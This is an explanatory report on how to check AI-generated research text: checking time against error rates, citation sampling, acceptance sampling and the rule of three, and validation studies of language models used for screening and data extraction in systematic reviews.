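| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. A tenfold increase in the error rate adds only 11.5 minutes of checking, whether the rate rises from 1% to 10% or from 3% to 30%. As the last column shows, an AI that makes fewer errors saves time but doesn't make the final text more accurate, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold, because the checker checks less. Making errors easier to find does improve the final text. If page pointers halved k to 2.5 minutes, only 0.42% of drafts would have an escaped error, and the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

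All this assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Suppose the checker believes it is 3% when it is really 30%. The checker then stops after 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the extra errors later waste an average of 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would lose only seven minutes, so it is much safer than underestimating it.

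### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against companies' official filings. Each brief had nine figures about three companies, and some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. By that count, checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

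In the main comparison, 12 of 40 draft briefs (30%) had an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it let no errors through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). At the stated time values, skipping those lookups saved 21 minutes per brief but led to 135 minutes of lost time later.

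The reviewer missed these errors because it didn't open the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did open such a line, it corrected the wrong figure. Warning the reviewer to treat the claimed track record as unverified barely helped, and it still missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer noted that the claimed 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

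The results fit the model less well in other ways. With accurate error rates, the reviewer almost always looked up either none or all nine of the figures, so checking grew with the logarithm only on average. Partial checks would still have been useful, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. The test also could not show whether the share of escaped errors stays constant as drafts improve, because nine lookups always found the error.

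The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that checking raises no false alarms. A literature review with 150 claim-source pairs could contain dozens of errors, so the model suits a single claim better than a whole report. The experiment tested one AI reviewer and no people, using planted errors and prices that real checkers seldom know. The prediction that too much trust leads to faster and worse work is more reliable than the exact times, because it holds for any relation between checking time and the chance of finding an error.

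Lijo cites suggestive evidence from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time, while those without it took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have had little reason to check its work, since the stakes in an experiment are low.

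### Cheap writing and expensive checking

Ma argues that science relied on papers being hard to write. Writing even a bad but plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which limited how many there were. AI has removed much of that work but hasn't made checking easier to the same degree. Each reader who checks a paper also has to repeat the work, whereas the paper is written only once. Ten readers who each checked the review in the worked example would spend about 200 hours in total, unless the first one published the results.

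Review time also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast, even though OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. An instant draft would raise the limit only to 3.7 times.

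AI can also do the checking, at prices that are already low. FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, or $14.40 in total for papers on which it completed an experiment. The agent built by Huang and colleagues cost $1.16 per claim at its most thorough, so it could check the 20 unsettled claims in the worked example for about $23. At the roughly $30 an hour the researchers paid their experts, 400 minutes of human work would cost about $200.

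Ma expects better AI to help but gives two reasons why it may not be enough. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Better generators also let one person produce many more papers, and someone still has to run even a better checker on each one. The first reason seems sound, but the second is weaker because a journal can check every submission with a cheap agent, running many copies at once.

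Human time is harder to expand, and how much of it is still needed depends largely on the agent's mistakes. Suppose 30 of the 150 pairs in the worked example are wrong, and an agent catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It flags 51 pairs in total. If a person spends eight minutes comparing each flagged claim with its source, this takes 408 minutes instead of the 750 for a full support check, but the agent still misses three errors. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the person would check only 33 pairs, which would take 264 minutes. Reducing false alarms can therefore save more than using a cheaper agent, provided that the agent still catches the errors.

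Ma proposes making reports easier for anyone to check. Authors would publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader who doubted one claim could inspect the links behind it without working out the whole paper's argument. The idea comes from mathematics, where such diagrams divide a long proof into small steps that software can verify. Most research has no equivalent software, and Ma has not yet measured whether blueprints save readers more time than authors spend making them. An AI could also produce a convincing blueprint for a bad paper, but a checker could test any one link without reading the rest.

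## Checking a sample or checking everything

Checking every citation in a long literature review can take more than 20 hours. Checking a random sample takes less time and can show roughly how common errors are, but the errors outside the sample stay in the text. If a checker draws 20 of 100 citations at random and corrects every mistake among them, 80% of the errors remain on average.

### Estimating an error rate

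The sample size needed for an estimate depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be, and much less on how many items there are. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a language model that screened 8,482 possible sources for a literature review. To measure how often the model agreed with human researchers, the team checked a random sample of 368 sources, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same precision would require only about 385 checks for a million sources, but 80 for a single report with 100 citations. Sampling therefore saves a lot of checking when measuring an AI system across many reports, but very little when measuring one report.

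These figures assume the worst case, an error rate near 50%. Lower rates need fewer checks for the same margin, but a margin of 5 points is not much use when the rate is only 8%. Stevenson (2021) calculates in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that measuring an infection rate of about 15% to within 3 points requires testing 545 cattle. Misattribution rates are often about that high, so telling apart two AI systems whose rates differ by a few points would take hundreds of support checks for each.

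### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a report has N citations, k of them bad, and the checker draws n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only C(N − k, n) of those samples contain no bad citation, so

chance of missing all k errors = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If five of 100 citations are bad and 20 are checked at random, the check misses all five only when they are among the 80 left unchecked. The chance of that is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 32%. The table gives the results for other numbers of errors, and its last two columns show how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

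| Bad citations in 100 | Sample of 20 misses them all | Checks needed, perfect checker | Checks needed, 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95 | Impossible |
| 2 | 64% | 78 | 97 |
| 3 | 51% | 63 | 79 |
| 5 | 32% | 45 | 56 |
| 10 | 10% | 25 | 32 |
| 20 | 1% | 13 | 17 |

The last column uses an extension of the formula for imperfect tests. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) applies it to shipments of salamanders that may carry a deadly fungus, and is the source of the 79 checks for three bad items. No number of checks is enough for a single bad citation, because a checker with 80% recall would miss it a fifth of the time even after checking all 100.

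Finding one error is also much easier than finding them all. If five of 100 citations are bad, a perfect checker who examines 45 will very probably find at least one of the five, but will find only two or three on average. The chance of finding all five is 1.6%. To raise that chance to 95%, the checker would have to examine 99 citations.

More careful checking does not solve this. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses the same formula for spot checks on whether a computer has run a language model correctly, and notes that a stricter test of each item does nothing about a bad item that the sample never includes. For removing errors, the relevant sum is simple:

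share of errors found = share of citations checked × recall

In a report with 100 claims, 60 quick checks with 60% recall find 36% of the errors on average, while 20 perfect checks find 20%. If each quick check takes a third as long as a perfect one, both options take the same total time, and the quick checks are the better choice provided they don't raise too many false alarms.

### What a clean sample proves

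If n randomly chosen items are checked and none has an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Sixty clean checks, for example, still allow an error rate of up to about 5%. The rule follows from the fact that if a share p of all items is bad, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported operations with no complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

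For a single report, the exact formula gives a somewhat tighter limit, because each check leaves fewer citations unchecked. If you check 60 of 100 citations and find no errors, probably at most three of the other 40 are bad. If you check only 20 and find no errors, as many as 12 of the other 80 could be bad.

Under the rule of three, showing that an AI system no longer needs checking requires checking many drafts. In the model of optimal checking time in *Counting the Bandages*, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Lijo calculates that certifying a system at that level takes 352 drafts, all checked and all free of errors. If one draft contained an error, the number would rise to about 560.

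A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the limit, would produce 352 drafts without an error only 24% of the time. The certificate covers only the kind of task tested, and it would be unwise to rely on it after the developer has changed the model.

Lijo's experiment found no natural errors in 140 AI-written financial briefs, which puts the error rate below 2.1%. Checking was worthwhile in this experiment only above 4.5%, so the review could be skipped. But the 140 briefs came from 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as independent. If briefs from the same set tended to be right or wrong together, there would be only 20 independent results, and the error rate could be as high as 14%.

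### Accepting or rejecting a report

An editor may need only a decision about whether to accept a report, not an estimate. Factories have long used acceptance sampling to make this kind of decision. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, traces the method to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. The army couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but testing none could have been disastrous in battle. It therefore tested a random sample from each batch and used the result to accept or reject the whole batch.

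The simplest plan sets a sample size n and a limit c, and rejects any batch whose sample contains more than c bad items. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the two risks that determine the choice of n and c. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an unacceptably bad one. Both are typically between 1% and 20%.

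The limit can be zero for fabricated references, but that would be too strict for misattribution, because about 8% of the citations in human-written medical papers are seriously wrong. With a sample of 20 and a limit of zero, a paper with eight bad citations out of 100 would fail 84% of the time. With a limit of two, that paper would pass 80% of the time, but a report with 20 bad citations out of 100 would still pass 18% of the time. A larger sample would reduce the risk of failing the paper and the risk of passing the report.

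A checker who rejects a report can go through all the remaining citations and correct them instead of throwing the report away. The table shows what happens if a perfect checker examines 20 of 100 citations and checks the other 80 only after finding an error in the first 20.

| Bad citations at the start | Average number of checks | Average number of bad citations left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.8 |
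| 2 | 49 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 74 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 92 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 99 | 0.1 |

When bad citations in a sample trigger a full check, a report with ten bad citations ends up with fewer errors on average than one with two, because its sample nearly always triggers the full check. Reports with only a few errors are left with the most after checking, and fabricated references usually occur in papers like these.

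In sequential sampling, the checker examines one item at a time and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it or continues. This usually takes fewer checks than a fixed-size sample, but the checker can't know in advance how many. Skip-lot sampling inspects only some of the batches, which could suit an AI system with a long clean record.

A stopping rule can also apply to a single claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes such a rule for a person who questions a language model about a claim and checks the evidence it offers. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is the highest chance that the check, as the person carries it out, would pass a false claim. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its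 answers.

If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. Each check that would pass a false claim half the time doubles the score, so five are needed (2⁵ = 32). Each check that would pass a false claim only a fifth of the time multiplies the score by five, so two are enough. The value of q has to hold for each new check even after a false claim has passed the earlier ones, so reading the same abstract five times doesn't count as five checks. The rule also rejects some true claims. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a true claim, a series of five would reject 23% of them.

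### How false alarms distort the result

A checker's false alarms push an estimated error rate upwards, a problem that *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* also allows for in disease surveys. Take a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. If 5% of citations are bad, it rightly flags 4% of all citations and wrongly flags 9.5%. The total, 13.5%, is nearly three times the true rate. Someone who knows both properties of the checker can work backwards to the true rate p:

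p = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

This gives (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were really 12% rather than 10%, the true error rate would be only 2.2%. A checker's accuracy varies with the material, so it is safer to have a person examine the flagged items than to rely on a correction.

False alarms do even more damage when a single flag is enough to reject a report. Under that rule, this checker would reject 88% of reports with 20 sound citations. Brunner leaves false alarms out of the salamander calculations, hoping that anyone with a positive result would run further, independent tests. A flagged report should also get further, independent checks before anyone rejects it.

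The rule of three gives a weaker guarantee when checks miss errors. If checks catch 80% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, so certifying Lijo's system would take about 440 drafts. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* concludes that, for animal diseases, only testing every individual with a perfect test could prove a population free of infection.

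### Choosing claims by importance and risk

A random sample is as likely to include a passing remark as the main finding. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspection should be heavier for more important characteristics and lighter where quality had been good. Huang and colleagues applied much the same idea to deep research reports, which can contain hundreds of claims, when they chose about 40 claims from each for experts to check.

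They first graded claims by importance on a five-point scale and set a quota for each level. The table shows their example quotas and the resulting numbers for a sample of 40.

| Importance | Effect of removing the claim | Quota | Claims out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The main argument fails | 40% | 16 |
| 4 | The argument is much weaker | 35% | 14 |
| 3 | The report is moderately weaker | 20% | 8 |
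| 2 | Little or no effect | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | The report improves | 0% | 0 |

If a level has too few claims to fill its places, the unused places go to the other levels. Within each level, riskier claims are more likely to be selected. An AI agent first judges every claim. Claims it considers supported get a weight of 1, the others get a higher weight ρ, and the chance of selection is proportional to the weight. Suppose a level has 30 claims, the agent considers 24 of them supported, and ρ is 3. The other six have a total weight of 18 out of 42, so the first draw picks one of them 43% of the time, compared with 20% if all claims had equal weight.

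Claims the agent trusts can still be selected for human checking, which matters because the agent makes mistakes. The agent Huang and colleagues used costs $0.62 per claim, or $186 for a report with 300 claims, before any human checking.

A sample of high-risk claims contains more errors than a random sample, but it overstates the error rate unless the calculation allows for how the sample was drawn. Suppose a tool flags 20 of 100 claims. A checker examines all 20 and finds eight errors, then examines a random 20 of the other 80 and finds one. The raw error rate is 9 in 40, or 22.5%. But the one error in the second group implies about four among the 80, so the best estimate for the report is 12%. For the same reason, the 27% share of naturally unsupported claims in Huang and colleagues' test set is not an estimate of the rate across all the sentences in those reports.

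### Checking only some of the disputes

Another way to save work is to have an agent check everything and people examine only some of the verdicts it disputes. Huang and colleagues tested this by replaying their experiment, in which experts had judged disputes raised by three successive agents. In each round, the replay applied the experts' decisions to a random share of the disputes and left the other verdicts unchanged. Accuracy on the hidden test claims started at 60.8%, and the table shows the resulting accuracy.

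| Disputes examined in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

By the end, examining 75% of the disputes scored 1.4 points lower than examining all of them, a difference of two claims out of 143. After the first round, the gap was 7 points. The gains in that round were roughly proportional to the share examined, as expected if checking a sample removes only the errors in it.

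The gap probably closed because a wrong verdict had several chances to be examined. When people examine 75% of disputes, a wrong verdict that all three agents dispute has a 0.25³ chance, or under 2%, of never being examined. When they examine 25%, the chance is 42%. The replay therefore supports skipping some disputes when another round of checking will follow, but it isn't evidence that a single check of 75% of disputes is nearly as good as a full one.

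### When one bad reference is a reason to check the rest

Errors with a common cause tend to occur together. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* confirmed 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers, and all 13 were in four of those papers, with seven in one, four in another and one in each of the other two. If a checker had found one of the 13 at random, there was an 85% chance that the same paper contained more. Some invented authors also appeared in more than one reference, so when a reference proves false, it is worth searching the rest of the list for the names in it.

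Fabricated citations are less heavily clustered in larger collections. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS. Forty-nine of the papers had one or two each, and the other four had between 4 and 13 each, together at least a quarter of the total.

One fabricated reference is a strong warning that a paper contains others, even where most affected papers have only one or two. According to the totals CIDRAP reports for the Lancet audit, papers with one fabricated reference had 0.44 more on average. If these papers were of ordinary length, about 1.2% of their other checked references were fabricated, nearly 300 times the overall rate. Checking the rest of a 60-reference list takes an hour at most, so one confirmed fabrication is enough reason to do it. It is also a reason to read the sources behind the neighbouring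 claims, since the author may have pasted the whole passage from a chatbot.

A single misattribution is weaker evidence, because a sample of 20 citations from an ordinary medical paper would contain one or two serious misattributions. The checker should first look at the other claims that cite the same source, since whoever misread it once may have misread it throughout. A misspelled author name is no reason to check anything else.

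Clustering also affects how to draw the sample. Choosing sources at random and checking every claim that cites them saves time, since each source needs only one reading. But if all five bad citations in a report come from one misread paper, a random sample of one fifth of the sources has an 80% chance of missing them all, compared with about a one in three chance for a random sample of one fifth of the citations.

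The same problem arises when someone tests an AI system on several reports. Stevenson gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of items from each group, and ρ, which now has a different meaning, measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a tester checks 20 claims from each of 20 reports, and ρ is 0.2. Then D is 4.8, and the 400 checks give only as much information as about 83 independent ones. Checking one claim from each of 400 reports would be far more informative, but slower. Huang and colleagues allowed for clustering by treating each report as one unit. By this method, their checking agent led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 to 23.3 points.

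### A mixed scheme

The three checks take such different amounts of work that it makes little sense to sample them all at the same rate. For a single report, a sensible approach is to run automated existence checks on every reference, then check support for every claim the conclusion depends on and for a random sample of the rest.

The checker can decide whether the conclusion depends on a claim by asking whether it would change if the claim were false. The imaginary review of tesmoline concludes that the drug is a good first treatment for most patients. That conclusion depends on the trial result and the claims about kidney disease and pregnancy, but not on the claim that a third of people over 60 have leg cramps.

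The review in the earlier example has 60 references and 150 claim-source pairs, and each source takes five minutes to read and each comparison three. If the checker covers the 40 pairs that the conclusion depends on and samples 30 of the other 110, and these 70 pairs cite 45 different sources, the support checks take 435 minutes instead of 750. Software can look up all 60 references in about six minutes, and a person might need another half hour for those it cannot match. Any open checks should start with the unsettled claims that the conclusion depends on.

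The sample of 30 should be random, not weighted by risk, because it is the only part of the scheme that can reveal errors nobody expected. If all 30 pairs are sound, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the other 80 are bad, assuming the checks themselves are reliable. If three are bad, the best estimate is that about eight more remain. Reading the last 15 sources and comparing the last 80 pairs to find them would take 315 minutes, or about 40 minutes per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error in a background claim would harm the people who use the review.

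## Validating AI screening and data extraction in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews have stricter checking rules than most research reports. Two people do each important step separately, then settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. Language models can now do part of this work, and a team that wants to use one needs to know how many errors it makes.

Screening means choosing the eligible studies from the hundreds or thousands of records that a database search returns. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts first, then the full texts of the studies that might qualify. The main danger is rejecting an eligible study, because nobody will look at it again. Fabricated references have appeared in some published reviews, but they are rarely a problem at this stage because the records come from databases.

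Data extraction means copying details from each chosen study into a standard table. For the imaginary trial by Harlow and Singh, the table would list 212 patients, 3.1 cramps a week with placebo and 1.6 with tesmoline. If someone swapped the two results, the drug would appear to cause cramps, and any average across trials that used the table would also be wrong.

One person working alone makes too many mistakes in both screening and data extraction. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimated 13% risk that a single person screening abstracts will wrongly exclude a relevant study. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) reports that earlier studies found extraction error rates of 34% to 36% for one person, 16% to 24% when a second person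 verifies the work, and 14% to 16% when two people extract the data independently. Cochrane requires two independent extractions for outcome data and considers them highly desirable for study characteristics. Even independent extraction by two people leaves many errors, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to match it.

### Recall and saved work

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, tested three models on five reviews by their own department in Bangkok. In a review of statin treatment, 30 of 2,890 records were eligible. Llama 3.1 passed 268 records, including 27 of the eligible ones. Three measures describe this result:

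recall = eligible studies passed / all eligible studies = 27/30 = 90%

number needed to screen = records passed = 268

workload reduction = (all records − records passed) / all records = 2,622/2,890 = 91%

Recall matters most in screening, because a missed study can bias the review's conclusion, while an extra record only takes some time to read. But a model that passed every record would have perfect recall and save no work. The AI in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers a two-year research programme, came close to doing this. It passed at least 99% of the eligible full texts, but also 78% to 94% of the ineligible ones.

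The table shows how many eligible studies each model found from titles and abstracts in the Bangkok reviews, with the number needed to screen in brackets.

| Review | Records | Eligible | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh to prevent hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 18 (117) | 18 (114) | 16 (32) |
| Antivirals after kidney transplants | 3,055 | 21 | 19 (314) | 20 (345) | 17 (56) |
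| Preventing osteoporotic fractures | 572 | 44 | 44 (131) | 44 (160) | 36 (102) |
| Statin treatment | 2,890 | 30 | 30 (135) | 27 (268) | 23 (100) |
| Cost-utility of heart failure drugs | 365 | 68 | 68 (127) | 67 (139) | 56 (87) |

Gemini and Llama found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies in every review, and Qwen found 77% to 89%. Across the five reviews, a team using Qwen would have had 377 records left to read and missed 33 eligible studies. A team using Gemini would have had 824 records left to read and missed two. Few reviewers would object to reading another 447 records to recover 31 eligible studies.

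To favour recall, the prompts told the models to pass a record whenever the abstract left a criterion unclear. Llama applied this instruction quite broadly, passing a hernia study in rodents on the grounds that it might offer insights relevant to humans.

These figures don't show how a model would do if it handled the whole selection alone. To judge each stage separately, Looareesuwan and colleagues put the missed studies back before testing the models on full texts. In the statin review, Llama passed 27 of the 30 eligible studies as abstracts and 28 as full texts. If it had done both stages in sequence, it would have kept 25 to 27 of them, a recall of 83% to 90%.

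### Why the validations disagree

Some other recent tests found better recall and others found worse, partly because they counted different records as relevant. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a living (continually updated) review of drugs for people who have lost the ability to feel pleasure. They spent three months writing prompts with 1,045 of the records, then tested the prompts on the remaining records and on two updates. The table compares the model's choices with the records that people passed after reading the abstract and with the studies they included after reading the full text.

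| | Passed by people as abstracts | GPT-4o also passed | Finally included | GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 290 | 265 (91%) | 60 | 60 (100%) |
| First update | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| Second update | 12 | 7 (58%) | 2 | 2 (100%) |

GPT-4o rejected 30 records that human screeners had let through, and none of the 30 ended up in the review. Screeners let doubtful abstracts through so they can read the full text before deciding, so a model that rejects such a record may well be right. Recall of the finally included studies is therefore the better measure. GPT-4o missed none of them, and it would have cut the screening work by 66% in the original review and by 79% and 86% in the updates. Those reductions don't account for the three months spent on the prompts.

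Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, report weaker results. They screened 1,888 records with two models and tested both on 150 records that people had labelled. Of the 80 relevant records in this sample, LLaMA 3.3 found 54 (67.5%) and LLaMA 4 Scout found 64 (80%). "Relevant" again meant worth a closer look. The finished review included only 32 studies, so most of the records the models missed would probably have been excluded later anyway.

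But the sample doesn't fit the rest of the review. If 53% of a random sample is relevant, about 1,000 of the 1,888 records should be relevant, but only 390 went on to full-text review. Either the sample was not an ordinary random one, or the people who labelled it used looser criteria, or the screening missed a great many relevant records. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed or reported low confidence, but not the records that both models confidently rejected. As many as 16 of the 80 could have been lost this way.

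The same model can do well in one test and badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 93 relevant references in a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks when it screened 790 records in batches of 100 (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026, *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*). But it found only 46% of the relevant records in a review of antibiotics for joint replacement (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*).

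The second test used as its standard the 26 records that people had passed at abstract screening, 15 of which entered the review. Gemini found 12 of the 26, so it missed at least three of the 15. The choice of standard therefore explains only part of the gap between the tests. The prompts also differed, and the Cochrane review came out before Gemini's training data ended, so the list of included studies may have been in that data.

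Screening results can also vary with the size of the batch and the day of the test. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant references when it received 200 records at a time, but 48% when it received 400. With the same prompt, GPT-5 excluded 103 of the 165 records in the joint replacement review on its first run and 126 three weeks later. A published recall figure is therefore a weak reason to trust a model on a new review with different criteria and prompts.

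### What a perfect score proves

A model that finds every eligible study may simply have been lucky, because most reviews have few eligible studies to find. The exact form of the rule of three gives the lowest recall, R, that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a model has found all n eligible studies:

R = 0.05^(1/n)

If a model finds all 20 eligible studies in a validation sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 86%. A model that misses one eligible study in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 20.

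| Eligible studies, all found | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The 60 studies that GPT-4o found in the original living review are fairly good evidence of its sensitivity. The two updates, which included one and two studies, provide almost no evidence. For the hernia review, where two models found 18 of 18, this formula gives a lower limit of 85% for sensitivity. Looareesuwan and colleagues used another formula and got 77%.

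A review with fewer than 59 eligible studies cannot establish that a model's recall is at least 95%, even if the model finds them all. Combining reviews helps by providing more studies. Across the five Bangkok reviews, Gemini found 179 of 181 eligible studies, which puts its recall at about 96% or more if recall is the same for every topic. Recall may differ by topic, since both missed studies were in the transplant review.

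A weaker alternative is to check a random sample of the records that the model rejected. Gemini rejected 3,820 records in the hernia review. If a person had checked 300 of them and found nothing eligible, the rest could still have included as many as 36 eligible studies, twice as many as the model had found. A team learns more by testing the model on known eligible studies, for example from an older review of the same question. The team must not use those studies to write the prompt, because the model would then do better on them than on new ones.

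### A trial inside six reviews

Most tests of data extraction use finished reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) instead used six ongoing reviews to compare extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by Claude and verified by a person. The versions used were Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded.

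The reviews covered subjects from bereavement care to pain relief after chest surgery and supplied 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the items. Where they differed, adjudicators checked the published article without knowing which method had produced which data.

| | Claude and a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall (share of available data extracted correctly) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
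| Precision (share of extracted data that is correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Major errors, defined as those that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, averaged nearly four per study with Claude's help and four without it. Fabricated data were somewhat more common with Claude but also occurred without it. Most errors with either method were omissions.

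The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the published margins of error imply. Those margins, about 0.6 points either way, treat all 9,341 items as independent, although each study supplied about 148 of them. If items from the same study were slightly alike (a ρ of 0.05 in the design effect formula), the margins would widen to about 1.7 points. The results are good evidence that Claude with a human checker did about as well as people alone, but weaker evidence that it did better.

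The median saving was 41 minutes, but the effect on time varied widely between reviews. In a review of counselling to prevent heart disease, which needed more than 460 items per study, the median time fell from 184 minutes to 106 with Claude's help. In the review of nerve blocks for surgical pain, it rose from 60 minutes to 85. Gartlehner and colleagues also found it hard to track time consistently.

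### Newer tests of extraction

A replication with a newer model is under way. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, has no results yet. The researchers will compare data extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human checker with extraction by two people, using 100 randomised trials in children. They will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month to see whether the model's answers change, and ask the model to find its own errors. It would have to find them reliably before anyone could leave out the human checker.

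Elicit, a company that sells an AI tool for systematic reviews, reports that in a completed randomised trial of its own product, the tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, which matched experienced human reviewers. The company has an interest in this result. The hallucination rate also does not count data that the tool failed to extract. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, missed data were about seven times as common as fabricated data.

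Other results for Elicit vary widely. Elicit publicises an evaluation by the German organisation VDI/VDE that found 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones, or 99.4% accuracy. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) found 81.4% accuracy on 602 data points from studies of skin conditions, compared with 86.7% for human reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two are equally accurate. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, which used reviews of glaucoma research, found that 51.4% of 1,274 responses were accurate and 22.4% were missing.

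Some of this variation comes from the data items. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tested Elicit on 30 articles. Elicit extracted the study design completely for all 30, but extracted an item specific to the review completely for only 22. Statistical results are often difficult too. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model agreed with a human reviewer on about 91% of study characteristics in one review but on only 77.5% of statistical results. Errors can also cluster in one kind of item. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports that Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants. Most often, Claude had failed to work out a number that the article only implied. A checker with little time could start with the numbers of participants.

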